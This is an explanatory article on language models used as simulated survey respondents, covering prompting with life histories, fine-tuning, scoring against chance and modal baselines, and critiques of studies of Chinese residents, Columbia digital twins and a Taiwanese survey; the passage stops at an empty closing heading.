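# Why language models that simulate survey respondents plateau on value-laden preferences

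## What is a simulated survey respondent, and how is it scored?

A simulated survey respondent is a language model that a researcher asks to answer a survey question as one particular person would. The researcher gives the model some information about the person, along with the question and its answer options, and records the option the model picks. If the real person has answered the same question, the researcher can compare the two answers. Simulation is appealing because interviewing people is slow and expensive, and because a local government, for example, can rarely go back to the same residents with five versions of a parking scheme. Hou and Wang (2026) call these simulations "synthetic respondents" in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, and many researchers use "digital twin" for a simulation built from one real individual's own answers or interviews.

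Researchers disagree about how faithfully such simulations represent individuals. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated residents of an urban community in China and found that accuracy levelled off near 50%. They attributed this to the difficulty of inferring subjective preferences from biography. Their questionnaire, like most, mixed factual questions with preference questions. A factual question is about a respondent's circumstances or behaviour, such as whether their building has a lift, which someone else could in principle check. A preference question is about what a respondent wants, values or thinks fair, such as how neighbours should share the cost of installing a lift, and the respondent's own answer is the only record of that.

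### Silicon samples

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. These probabilities depend on the text so far. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is the more likely word.

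They reasoned that a description of a person should shift the odds of survey answers in the same way. So they wrote short first-person backstories for thousands of real participants in American surveys, including three waves of the American National Election Studies. They then had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete each backstory, and called the result a silicon sample. The journal version came out in 2023, and much of the later work builds on it.

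The backstories also dealt with a sampling problem. People who write on the internet are not representative of voters, so a model's default answers are skewed. But if the model gets P(V | B) right, the probability of a vote V for a person with background B, a researcher can correct the skew by averaging the model's answers over the backgrounds in a representative survey. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 human judges could not tell its lists from real ones. They judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

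All of this concerned groups, and Argyle and colleagues wrote that their idea "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual". Even for groups, later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (median correlation −0.03) when the prompt didn't name the country. Naming it raised the median to 0.52.

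### What goes into the prompt

Later researchers simulated individuals. For example, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults one by one in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the paper's November 2026 revision, a standing instruction tells the model that it is "simulating a specific real survey respondent" and should answer "exactly as this person would". The model then receives material about the person, followed by up to four questions with their options. For each multiple-choice question, it must repeat one of the options word for word.

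Studies differ mostly in what they tell the model about the person. The least detailed version gives only demographics. Park and colleagues used five attributes (ideology, party, race, gender and age) in the style of the older backstories: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." A short self-description is a paragraph in the person's own words, like one they might give a stranger. One participant wrote that they were 20, lived in New York with both parents and a younger sister, and liked sports and the outdoors.

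A life history is much longer. Park and colleagues' participants talked for about two hours with an automated voice interviewer, which began by asking for their life story. The participants' side of the conversation averaged 6,491 words. Chen and colleagues had trained fieldworkers conduct the interviews and collected about 13,000 Chinese characters per resident, covering upbringing, work and migration, family, and community life and values. The American interviews also asked about current social issues and the Chinese ones about personal values, so these life histories already contain some opinions.

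Finally, reference answers are the person's known answers to other survey questions, which the researcher shows the model as examples. Chen and colleagues supplied at most ten. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans so that others could use them to build simulations. Researchers often combine inputs. Chen and colleagues compared four prompts: the question alone, with a life history, with reference answers, and with both.

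Rich inputs bring a risk of leakage. Hou and Wang point out that if the interview already contains the answer, the model is retrieving it rather than predicting it. Park and colleagues removed the target questions from the survey answers they showed the model. They also dropped 27 of their 177 multiple-choice questions because they nearly duplicated an interview question. Some answers remain in the transcripts because people volunteered them. By the researchers' count, interviewees stated the answer to about one in ten scored questions.

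A score therefore measures the whole procedure, not just the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices researchers must make: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of administering the questionnaire's scales.

### Training the model

Everything described so far changes only the text given to the model, not the model itself. The model's abilities come from next-token training. A developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually post-train it, which means training it further to follow instructions and give responses that people rate highly. The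 chat models that most people use are post-trained.

How a researcher gets an answer depends on whether the model is a base model or a post-trained one. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 survey and behavioural data sets, used the probabilities that a base model assigns to the option letters. It asked post-trained models to write out a percentage for each option instead, because these percentages came closer to human answers than the models' token probabilities did.

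Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific data set. For survey simulation, each training example pairs a prompt about a person with the option that person chose. Chen and colleagues kept the next-token objective but applied it only to the answer, so the penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the person's actual choice. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

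Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a given table of weights, LoRA trains two thin tables whose product has the same shape as the original, and adds that product to it. If the original is 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains one table of 4,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,000, for a total of 64,000 numbers. Both Chen and colleagues and Park and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning lets the model learn from other respondents' answers, sometimes including their answers to the question being tested, so the two approaches differ in how much information the model gets as well as in method.

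### One person or a whole population

Population-level accuracy measures how well simulated answers reproduce a group's averages and spread, while individual-level accuracy measures how well they reproduce each person's own answers. A simulation can be perfect on the first measure and score zero on the second. For example, if Ana and Bo vote for a new lift and their neighbours Chandra and Dev vote against it, a simulation that reverses all four votes gets the two-to-two total right but gets every person's vote wrong.

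A simulation can also match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In an example from Hou and Wang, 30% of one group and 70% of another, equally large group support a proposal. A simulation that puts both groups at 50% gets the overall figure right but misses the 40-point difference between them. Predicting individuals well doesn't guarantee an accurate population either. A simulation can match many people by giving everyone the most common answer, but its population will then show far less disagreement than the real one.

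Whether to score a simulation on group totals or on individual answers depends on its use. A pollster may need only accurate totals. Chen and colleagues argue that community work needs accurate predictions for individuals, since one ground-floor resident who refuses to share the cost can block a lift that the other residents want.

### Scoring one question

Suppose 100 residents answer a survey question about who should pay for the lift. Of these, 45 say upper floors should pay more, 25 say everyone should pay equally, 20 say only users should pay, and 10 say the city should pay.

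Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers on which the model picks the same option as the person. If the simulation matches 60 of the 100 residents, its accuracy is 60%. (Over a full questionnaire, researchers usually calculate this share for each person and then average across people.) The chance level is the accuracy of picking an option at random, which is 25% here because there are four options. The modal baseline is the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer. Here, 45 of the 100 residents chose the most common answer, "upper floors pay more", so the baseline is 45%.

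People do not always give the same answer twice. If the researcher asks again two weeks later and 80 of the 100 choose the same option as before, retest agreement is 80%. Researchers commonly treat this as the highest accuracy a simulation could reach, though it may not be a true ceiling. Normalised accuracy divides a simulation's accuracy by retest agreement, so a simulation with 60% accuracy scores 60 / 80, or 75%.

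That figure sounds better than it is, because the modal guess, which uses no information about any individual, gets 45 / 80, or 56%. A stricter measure starts counting from the modal baseline:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − modal baseline) / (retest agreement − modal baseline)

For the invented question, this is (60 − 45) / (80 − 45), or 43%. Zero means the simulation does no better than predicting the same answer for everybody, and a negative value means it does worse.

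A population-level score can rank the same simulations quite differently. Hu and colleagues count how much of one set of answers would have to move to another option to turn it into the other set, and compare the result with a uniform guess. The residents' real answers are 20 moves away from an even split of 25 each. If the simulation's totals are 60, 25, 10 and 5, it is 15 moves away from the real answers, and it scores 100 × (1 − 15/20), or 25. (Hu and colleagues divide by an average over the whole data set, since the ratio breaks down when people really do split evenly.)

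| Way of answering | Exact match | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random option | 25% | 31% | −57% | 0 |
| Correct totals, dealt out to residents at random | 31.5% | 39% | −39% | 100 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 45% | 56% | 0% | −175 |
| The simulation | 60% | 75% | 43% | 25 |

The 31.5% is the sum of the squared shares of the options (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10²). A simulator that reproduces the population's totals perfectly but knows nothing about individuals therefore scores lower on exact match than one that always guesses the most common answer, even though the second simulator's answers badly misrepresent the population. Exact match favours naming the likeliest option every time, even when it is only slightly likelier than the others.

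The choice of measure greatly affects how accurate a simulation appears. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues report a chance level of 35%, a modal baseline of 59.3% and retest agreement of 79.5%. Their simulations from demographics alone reached 60.4%. That is 76% of retest agreement, the normalised accuracy, but it closes only about 5% of the gap between the modal baseline and retest agreement. An earlier version of their study became known for a normalised accuracy of 85% for simulations from interviews. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, and many others repeat that figure. The revision instead reports raw accuracy next to retest agreement, which is easier to judge.

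The modal baseline requires knowing the most common answer to each question. Park and colleagues took these answers from the people they were simulating, which a researcher studying a new population could not do. When they used the public 2022 survey instead, the baseline scored 56.3% on the 132 questions that could be compared.

Some studies also use "accuracy" to mean how close two answers are, rather than whether they match exactly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) calculates closeness as one minus the distance between the person's answer and the simulation's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, closeness is 0.833, while exact match is zero. Random answers score 0.629 on the study's outcomes. Toubia and colleagues use the same kind of measure for their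 retest figure of 81.72%, so its similarity to Park and colleagues' 79.5%, which is on a different scale, is a coincidence.

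## What did the study of residents' life histories find?

Chen and colleagues, of Renmin University of China, wanted to let local officials try a policy on simulated residents before putting it to real ones. Their May 2026 paper presents a data set, a comparison of 18 language models, a fine-tuned model and a website that runs the simulations. The fine-tuned model reached 51.6% accuracy, slightly more than the best of the 18. The claim that accuracy levels off near 50% rests mainly on the comparison of the 18 models, which used prompting alone.

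### The residents and the questionnaire

The researchers worked with the local residential committee to identify the issues residents raised most often, and turned these into 50 single-choice questions in nine domains. Property management and civic engagement have eight questions each, lifts have seven and parking has six. The other 21 cover disputes between neighbours, local services, public deliberation, volunteering and shared space.

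They then recruited 92 long-term residents of one community, 51 women and 41 men, ranging in age from their twenties to their eighties. Forty had a middle-school education or less, and 29 had a university education. Each resident gave one interview of about two hours, with one part for the life history and the other for the questionnaire.

For the benchmark, the researchers chose 60 residents who had given detailed, complete and unambiguous answers. This selection probably helps the models, since people who give vague or partial answers are likely to be harder to simulate. Of the 3,000 possible answers to the 50 questions, only 2,291 were usable. The others were unusable because the resident declined the question, the question did not apply, or the reply did not clearly match one option.

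The same ten questions served as reference questions for every resident, and the other 40 formed the test. The researchers calculated each resident's exact-match accuracy on the test questions and averaged it across residents.

### What the 18 models scored

Nine of the models came from OpenAI, seven from Chinese developers, one from Google and one from xAI. The most recent OpenAI models were two small versions of GPT-5.4. The study included none of Anthropic's Claude models and predated GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so its results cover models available up to the spring of 2026.

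Each model answered under all four prompts. Adding a life history raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 points when the prompt had no reference answers, and by 3.1 points when it did. Some models gained much more. Without reference answers, GPT-5-nano rose from 29.2% to 43.1% and Qwen2.5-32B from 24.0% to 37.4%. With reference answers, Qwen3-32B rose from 41.1% to 49.4% and GPT-4.1 from 41.4% to 49.1%. The smaller average gain with reference answers suggests that a model can get some of the same information from ten of a person's answers as from their life history.

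The best scores came from prompts with both inputs. The costs below are for the whole evaluation, in Chinese yuan.

| Model | Accuracy with both inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.7% | 6.54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.5% | 1.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 38.12 |
| GPT-5 | 47.7% | 13.84 |

Cost is the paper's main practical concern. GPT-4.1 cost 25 times as much as Qwen2.5-72B and scored slightly lower, but the differences in accuracy are too small to rank these models with confidence. If the unusable answers are spread evenly over the questionnaire, the test contains about 1,830 answers. With that many answers, a score near 50% has a standard error (the typical chance fluctuation) of about 1.2 points, or more if one resident's answers tend to be right or wrong together. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a gap of 0.2 points is still very weak evidence that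 one model is more accurate.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these scores that larger models do not simulate residents better. They describe GLM-5 as mid-scale, which is wrong by total size. *GLM-5*, an article on the model's February 2026 release, gives it 744 billion parameters (weights), of which 40 billion are active for any one token. The correction doesn't weaken their conclusion, because GLM-5 has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B and scored almost the same.

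They have weaker evidence for their claim that simulating residents depends on understanding values rather than on logic. When given only the question, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which they class as reasoning models, scored 27.5%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 37.2%. But a model given only the question knows nothing about the resident, so these scores can't show how well it reasons about one.

The first two reference answers helped most, but going from eight to ten still added about one point on average. (The paper's results section gives this as an average over all 18 models, while its methods section describes varying the number of answers for only three.) The researchers stopped at ten, so it's unclear whether more answers would have kept helping.

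### What one answer for everyone would score

A score of 49.7% is more than double the researchers' chance level of 21.1%. The main text gives no modal baseline, but two of the paper's other results show it must be fairly high.

The researchers turned off randomness for every model but one. When such a model sees only the question, it gives every resident the same answer. Its score therefore can't exceed the modal baseline, which is the score from giving every resident the most common answer to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.2% under these conditions, so the modal baseline is at least 37.2%.

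The fine-tuning experiments raise that minimum. The researchers tried all 16 combinations of what the prompts contained during training and during testing. In four of these, the test prompts contained nothing about the resident, so the model again had to give everyone the same answer. The lowest of the 16 scores, 46.5%, came from a combination in which the model did see life histories during testing. The four combinations that gave everyone the same answer therefore all scored more than 46.5%, and the modal baseline must be at least as high as the best of them.

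Given each resident's life history and ten of their answers, GLM-5 scored at best about three points higher than a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer, and it may have scored lower. A model that doesn't beat this baseline could still be useful in a community researchers haven't surveyed, because they wouldn't know the most common answers there. But simulating particular residents requires telling them apart, and an accuracy near 50% is weak evidence that the models did so.

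The high baseline also makes the gain from life histories harder to interpret. The question-only scores in the main text range from 24.0% to 37.2%, well below what a single answer sheet can achieve. A life history could therefore raise a model's score without telling it anything distinctive about the resident. Any of the 60 histories would show that the respondent was a long-term resident of a Chinese urban community, and this alone might move a model towards answers that are common there. The models with the largest gains from life history alone, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5-nano, also started with very low scores. Giving the model a different resident's life history and measuring how much of the gain remains could separate the two effects, but none of the benchmark's four prompts does this.

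### Removing parts of the life history

The researchers tested which parts of a life history matter. They divided each history into four blocks: upbringing; work and education; family; and community life and values. They then ran an ablation, which means removing parts of an input to see how the result changes, and tried all 16 combinations of blocks, from none to all four.

Most models did best with all four blocks, and no smaller set was consistently better. GPT-5.4-mini got nearly all of its improvement from a single block, while Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-5-nano kept improving with each added block. Which blocks a model received sometimes mattered more than how many, and a few single blocks gave lower accuracy than no life history. As with the reference answers, the paper is inconsistent about how many models this covers, because the results section refers to all 18 and the methods section to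 two.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's later statement that accuracy is largely insensitive to the detail of the profile. If a model's accuracy improves with each of the four blocks, it has not yet levelled off as information about the person is added. It may level off soon after the fourth block, but these results can't show that.

The main text doesn't identify which block contributed most to the gain. The fourth block is the most likely to contain opinions similar to those in the questionnaire. If most of the gain came from that block, the models may have been reusing opinions that residents had already expressed. A large gain from upbringing and work history would be better evidence that a model can infer preferences from biography, which is the ability the paper's conclusion is about.

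### A probe inside one model

Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect of life histories inside Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights are public. The model processes text through a stack of 64 layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which the next layer updates.

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these hidden states. For each answer option, it multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the option with the highest score. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe predicts residents' answers well from a given layer, that layer contains information about those answers in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

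The researchers trained probes on every layer of the model under four conditions: no context, a full life history, a life history with reference answers, and a control text of the same length as a life history, made of shuffled text from other residents. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes performed near the chance level of 21.1% whatever the model had read. From about layer 13, they did better when the model had read the resident's life history than when it had read the control text. The gap peaked at 7.0 points at layer 46. The control text gave almost no advantage over no context.

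The researchers conclude that the model turns biography into attitudes between these layers. The probe supports a more modest claim, that the model's middle and later layers contain more information about a resident's answers after it reads the resident's life history than after it reads scrambled text. Even this claim is open to some doubt, because the scrambled text is out of order and also comes from other people. A coherent life history from a different resident might have produced part of the same gap.

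A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, notes that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, while the model judged statements true or false and was instructed to answer incorrectly. They broke the model's hidden states down into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer.

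When Tiwari and colleagues then removed features that appeared on both lists, up to 27% of the model's answers changed. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. So some of what a probe detects may drive the model's answers, but researchers have to intervene in the model to find out which part. For the simulated residents, they could copy the hidden states produced by one resident's life history into a run on another resident and check whether the answer changes to match the first resident's.

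The layer numbers also need caution, because layer 46 may be where residents' answers are easiest to read without being where the model works them out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an experiment on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the parts of a model that represented the objects affected its answer, even though probes could barely read the count from those parts. In the final layer, probes could read the count from them easily, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

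A linear probe can also perform poorly when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the information may be in a form that only a more complex probe can extract. The near-chance scores in the first ten layers are therefore weak evidence that those layers lack the information.

### The claim of a fundamental limit

Chen and colleagues write that the plateau suggests "fundamental limits on how well current LLMs can infer subjective preferences" from biography. They expect that overcoming them will require "modelling advances that go beyond the next-token formulation we use here".

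Earlier in the paper, they give a different explanation, that the bottleneck is "the lack of individual-level information", which life histories supply. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the models lack information, researchers should collect more of it, and existing models may then do well. But longer interviews will help little if the models can't use the information they already have. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because it never gives a model much more information than the amount at which accuracy seems to level off. It also tests only models that work by next-token prediction, so it offers no direct evidence that another approach would do better.

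The claim is about subjective preferences, but the main text doesn't give separate scores for factual and preference questions, and a combined score of 50% is compatible with very different results. If a quarter of the test questions were factual and the models got 80% of those right, they must have got 40% of the preference questions right. But the models may have done worse on the factual questions, since a life history may never mention details such as whether the building has a lift. If they got only 30% of those right, their accuracy on preferences would be about 57%, which would make preferences the easier part. The researchers could check this with the answers they already have.

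The researchers interviewed each resident only once, so they could not calculate retest agreement in the same way. Some residents would probably choose differently if asked again, especially about a cost-sharing scheme they had never considered before. A simulation with 50% accuracy would be doing rather well if residents repeated 60% of their answers, but would be missing a lot if they repeated 90%. Without a second interview, we cannot know how much of the remaining 50% any method could have predicted.

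It is also unclear how much of each life history the prompts included. The paper describes the profiles as much longer than those in earlier work, but also as distilled from the transcripts. A prompt with both inputs cost only three to four times as much per call as the question alone, which is surprisingly little if it included a full transcript of some 13,000 characters. The fine-tuned model could take at most 2,048 tokens of input. Even at two characters per token, that is about 4,000 characters, less than a third of an average transcript. If the prompts contained shortened profiles, the plateau may partly reflect what was left out.

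The figure of 50% also depends on which questions the researchers ask. In a separate experiment, they drew domains at random for training and tested on the rest. When only one domain remained for testing, Qwen2.5-72B scored 64.1% with prompting alone. When eight remained, the best prompted model scored about 45%. The higher figure is imprecise because a single domain has at most eight questions, and it may reflect a domain in which most residents agree. Still, a different mix of topics could have produced a plateau at 45% or 60% with the same models and residents.

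The researchers are more cautious about generalising to other communities than to other models. All their data come from one community, and they don't claim that the same percentages would hold elsewhere. They do expect the same general pattern, with prompting levelling off far below what policy work needs, and they call for other researchers to repeat the study in other communities.

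## Is 50% accuracy close to chance?

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a question with two options. In the residents' study by Chen and colleagues, chance accuracy was 21.1%, about what would be expected from guessing among four or five options. Luck therefore can't explain the best prompted model's 49.7% accuracy.

The model therefore had some useful information, though not necessarily about individual residents. GPT-4o-mini, for example, beat chance by 16 points without any information about who was answering.

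### Why beating chance is easy

Answers to most survey questions are lopsided. If 90% of residents want better lighting in the courtyard, guessing at random between yes and no scores 50%, while always answering yes scores 90%. With k options, random guessing scores 1/k however people answer. Always choosing the most common answer scores more than that unless people are evenly split across the options. A model can therefore beat chance with only a rough estimate of which answers are common.

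To beat the modal baseline, a model has to give some people an answer other than the most common one. Each time it does, it gains a match if it is right and loses one if the person did give the common answer. In the invented lift survey described earlier, the simulation gave 40 of the 100 residents something other than the most common answer. To get from the baseline of 45% to its score of 60%, it had to gain 15 more matches than it lost. It could have done this by being right about 25 of the 40 and wrong about 10 who had chosen the common answer. The other five would have chosen a third option, so the common answer would have been wrong for them too. To gain more matches than it loses consistently, a model needs information that distinguishes one resident from another.

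A model may have information about individuals and still score below the baseline because it incorrectly estimates how common each answer is in the population.

### Simple predictors with the same information

A lookup table is a tougher comparison than the modal baseline. For any combination of demographics, it returns the most common answer among real people with that combination. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares such a table with four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Meta's Llama family. Both the table and the models received only demographics. The researchers built the table from half of the real respondents and tested it on the other half.

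On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best model and the table both scored 58.9%. Logistic regression, a standard method that estimates the probability of each answer from a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, scored 62.2%. The models did much worse on 16 values questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, scoring between 17.0% and 27.7% against the table's 38.8%. The table still did better when near misses got credit. Its answers were off by an average of 1.74 scale steps, while the models' single answers were off by at least 1.83.

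Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude that a model simulating an individual adds nothing to what the person's demographics already imply. That is a fair description of the American result, but the best model matched the table, which came from about 7,000 real Americans, without being fitted to their answers. Such a model could be useful where nobody has run a survey, although the World Values Survey result suggests that it has much poorer information about groups outside the United States.

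A model given only demographics could fail because it uses them badly or because they reveal little about a person's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested both possibilities on a Lithuanian survey about work. They used 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Each model received eleven facts about an employee, such as age, position and years of service, and forecast the employee's answers to 68 questions. All 14 produced worse forecasts than simply using how often other respondents gave each answer.

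The main reason was that the models' average forecasts differed from how the employees actually answered. The models distinguished between employees about as well as a regression trained on 163 real respondents, but that regression improved on the plain frequencies by only 1.0%. The eleven facts are apparently very weak predictors of how a person answers, so even a much better model would probably gain little from them.

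### The Columbia digital twins

Peng and colleagues gave their model far more information. Their participants had already answered the more than 500 questions in *Twin-2K-500*. The researchers created each digital twin by putting all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, in GPT-4.1's prompt. The questions included 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences and 14 on demographics. Most of the rest came from experiments on biases in judgement and a study of prices.

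The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms and online privacy to luxury goods, and put the same questions to the twins. The studies had 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes registered in advance. The researchers compared the twins' answers with those of the same model given less information, and with random answers. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

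| What the model received | Closeness to the person's answer | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The first column measures how close predictions are to people's answers, not how often they match exactly, so 0.748 is not comparable with the residents' 50%. Even poor predictions score high on closeness. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. The twins scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but the model that received nothing about the person scored 0.105 higher, which is 88% of the twins' gain. The difference between the full twins and those built from demographics alone was not statistically significant.

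This also weakens an earlier, more encouraging result. Toubia and colleagues reported that twins reached a closeness of about 72% on questions held out from *Twin-2K-500* itself, or 88% of people's own consistency on retest. They did not test twins built only from demographics, so their result could not show how much the other answers contributed.

Correlation measures something different, namely whether people who give higher answers than others also have twins that do. Here the additional answers helped, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins did contain some information about individuals. But it was weak. With a correlation of 0.2, a straight-line prediction from the twins' answers accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers. (The model that received no personal information scored above zero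 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

Peng and colleagues show how a model's answers can correlate better with people's real answers without getting any closer to them. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model with only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. This resembles the Lithuanian result, in which the models had some ability to rank people but got the general level of the answers wrong.

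The researchers also tested whether the 500 answers contained enough information to predict the outcomes. They trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, on the same personal data and other participants' answers to the outcome being predicted. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet they matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people and the closeness of XGBoost trained on about 75. So the language model probably failed to use some of the information, but much of the shortfall arises because the 500 answers contain little information about these particular outcomes.

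### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five patterns in the twins' errors. They call one of these insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the answer of the person it simulated, but only 0.175 away from the answer of the model given no information about the person.

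Another is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins built from demographics alone. The additional answers moved the twins' responses only slightly away from what the model would say about anyone of the same age, sex, politics and so on.

These distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they appear. A person's answer on a given day is partly noise that no predictor can anticipate, so two predictions will tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the person's answer. Any good predictor with limited information should also give less varied answers than the people it predicts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found more direct evidence of stereotyping. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

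Better information can reduce both problems. In their study of American adults, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person and with a generic simulation given no personal information. Simulations from demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, this reversed, and the simulations agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. These richer simulations also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic prediction. It's unclear why the Columbia twins didn't show the same reversal, but Park and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and their target questions were probably closer to the information in the prompt.

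The Columbia twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern the researchers call representation bias. This is likely because such people are better represented in the model's training text, but the study didn't test that explanation.

The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues count these differences as ideological biases and describe the twins as "pro-human" and "pro-technology".

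The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which an additional option changes how people choose between the existing ones. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected, and the twins did so strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The model may have learned the classic result from published research. If so, its success on famous experiments is weak evidence that it simulates people well. More personal information may not fix hyper-rationality either, since it didn't reduce the problem in the economic games that Park and colleagues ran.

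### Predicting new answers in Taiwan

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured exact matches and included the modal baseline. It used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Each model received a person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and predicted the person's answers to 14 others, with about 600 people per question. The 28 included related questions. For example, a model predicting a person's trust in political parties also received their answers about trust in other institutions.

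The prompt also gave the population's overall distribution of responses. If the distribution covered the 14 target questions, as its stated purpose of calibrating base rates implies, a model could match the modal baseline by picking the most common option for each question. Any score above the baseline would then have to come from information about the person.

| Method | Exact match | Within one step | Average error in steps |
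|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% | – | – |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 83.1% | 1.35 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 86.2% | 1.29 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 85.2% | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 85.7% | 1.17 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 88.2% | 0.95 |

The best language model beat the modal baseline by 5.5 percentage points, while Gemma3 beat it by only one. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, beat it by 11.7 points using the same personal information. However, the forest also learned from about 960 other respondents' answers to the target questions, while the language models had no such examples. Ku and colleagues say that the best language model achieved roughly 90% of the "supervised ceiling", meaning the forest's score. Measured from the modal baseline instead of zero, that figure falls to 47%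 (5.5 / 11.7). The forest's score isn't a true ceiling, since a better method might beat it.

About 70% of Qwen3.5's wrong answers were only one step away from the right one, but being nearly right is a poor test of whether a model can tell people apart. Logistic regression using only demographics was within one step almost as often. Half of the questions had four options, and on a four-point scale, always answering 2 is within one step of every answer except 4.

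Accuracy also varied by topic. The three models averaged 67.2% on which party would best improve welfare, but 23.3% on where respondents placed themselves between independence (0) and unification with China (10). Ku and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the difficulty of an 11-point scale. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because the random forest scored 56.1% on the same question, far higher than on the other two 11-point questions. Perhaps many respondents chose the same point and the forest learned this from their answers. Consistent with this, the forest's answers to the question varied less than people's, while those of Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss varied more.

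The researchers also suspected that safety training made the models evasive about sovereignty, so they tested versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Accuracy on the sovereignty question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Gemma3 but fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for gpt-oss, so evasiveness is at best a partial explanation.

Across all 14 questions, the forest's answers varied 72% as much as people's, compared with 84% for Qwen3.5 and 67% for Gemma3. Language models are therefore not the only models whose answers vary too little, which is another reason not to read too much into how similar the Columbia twins are to one another.

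### The scores side by side

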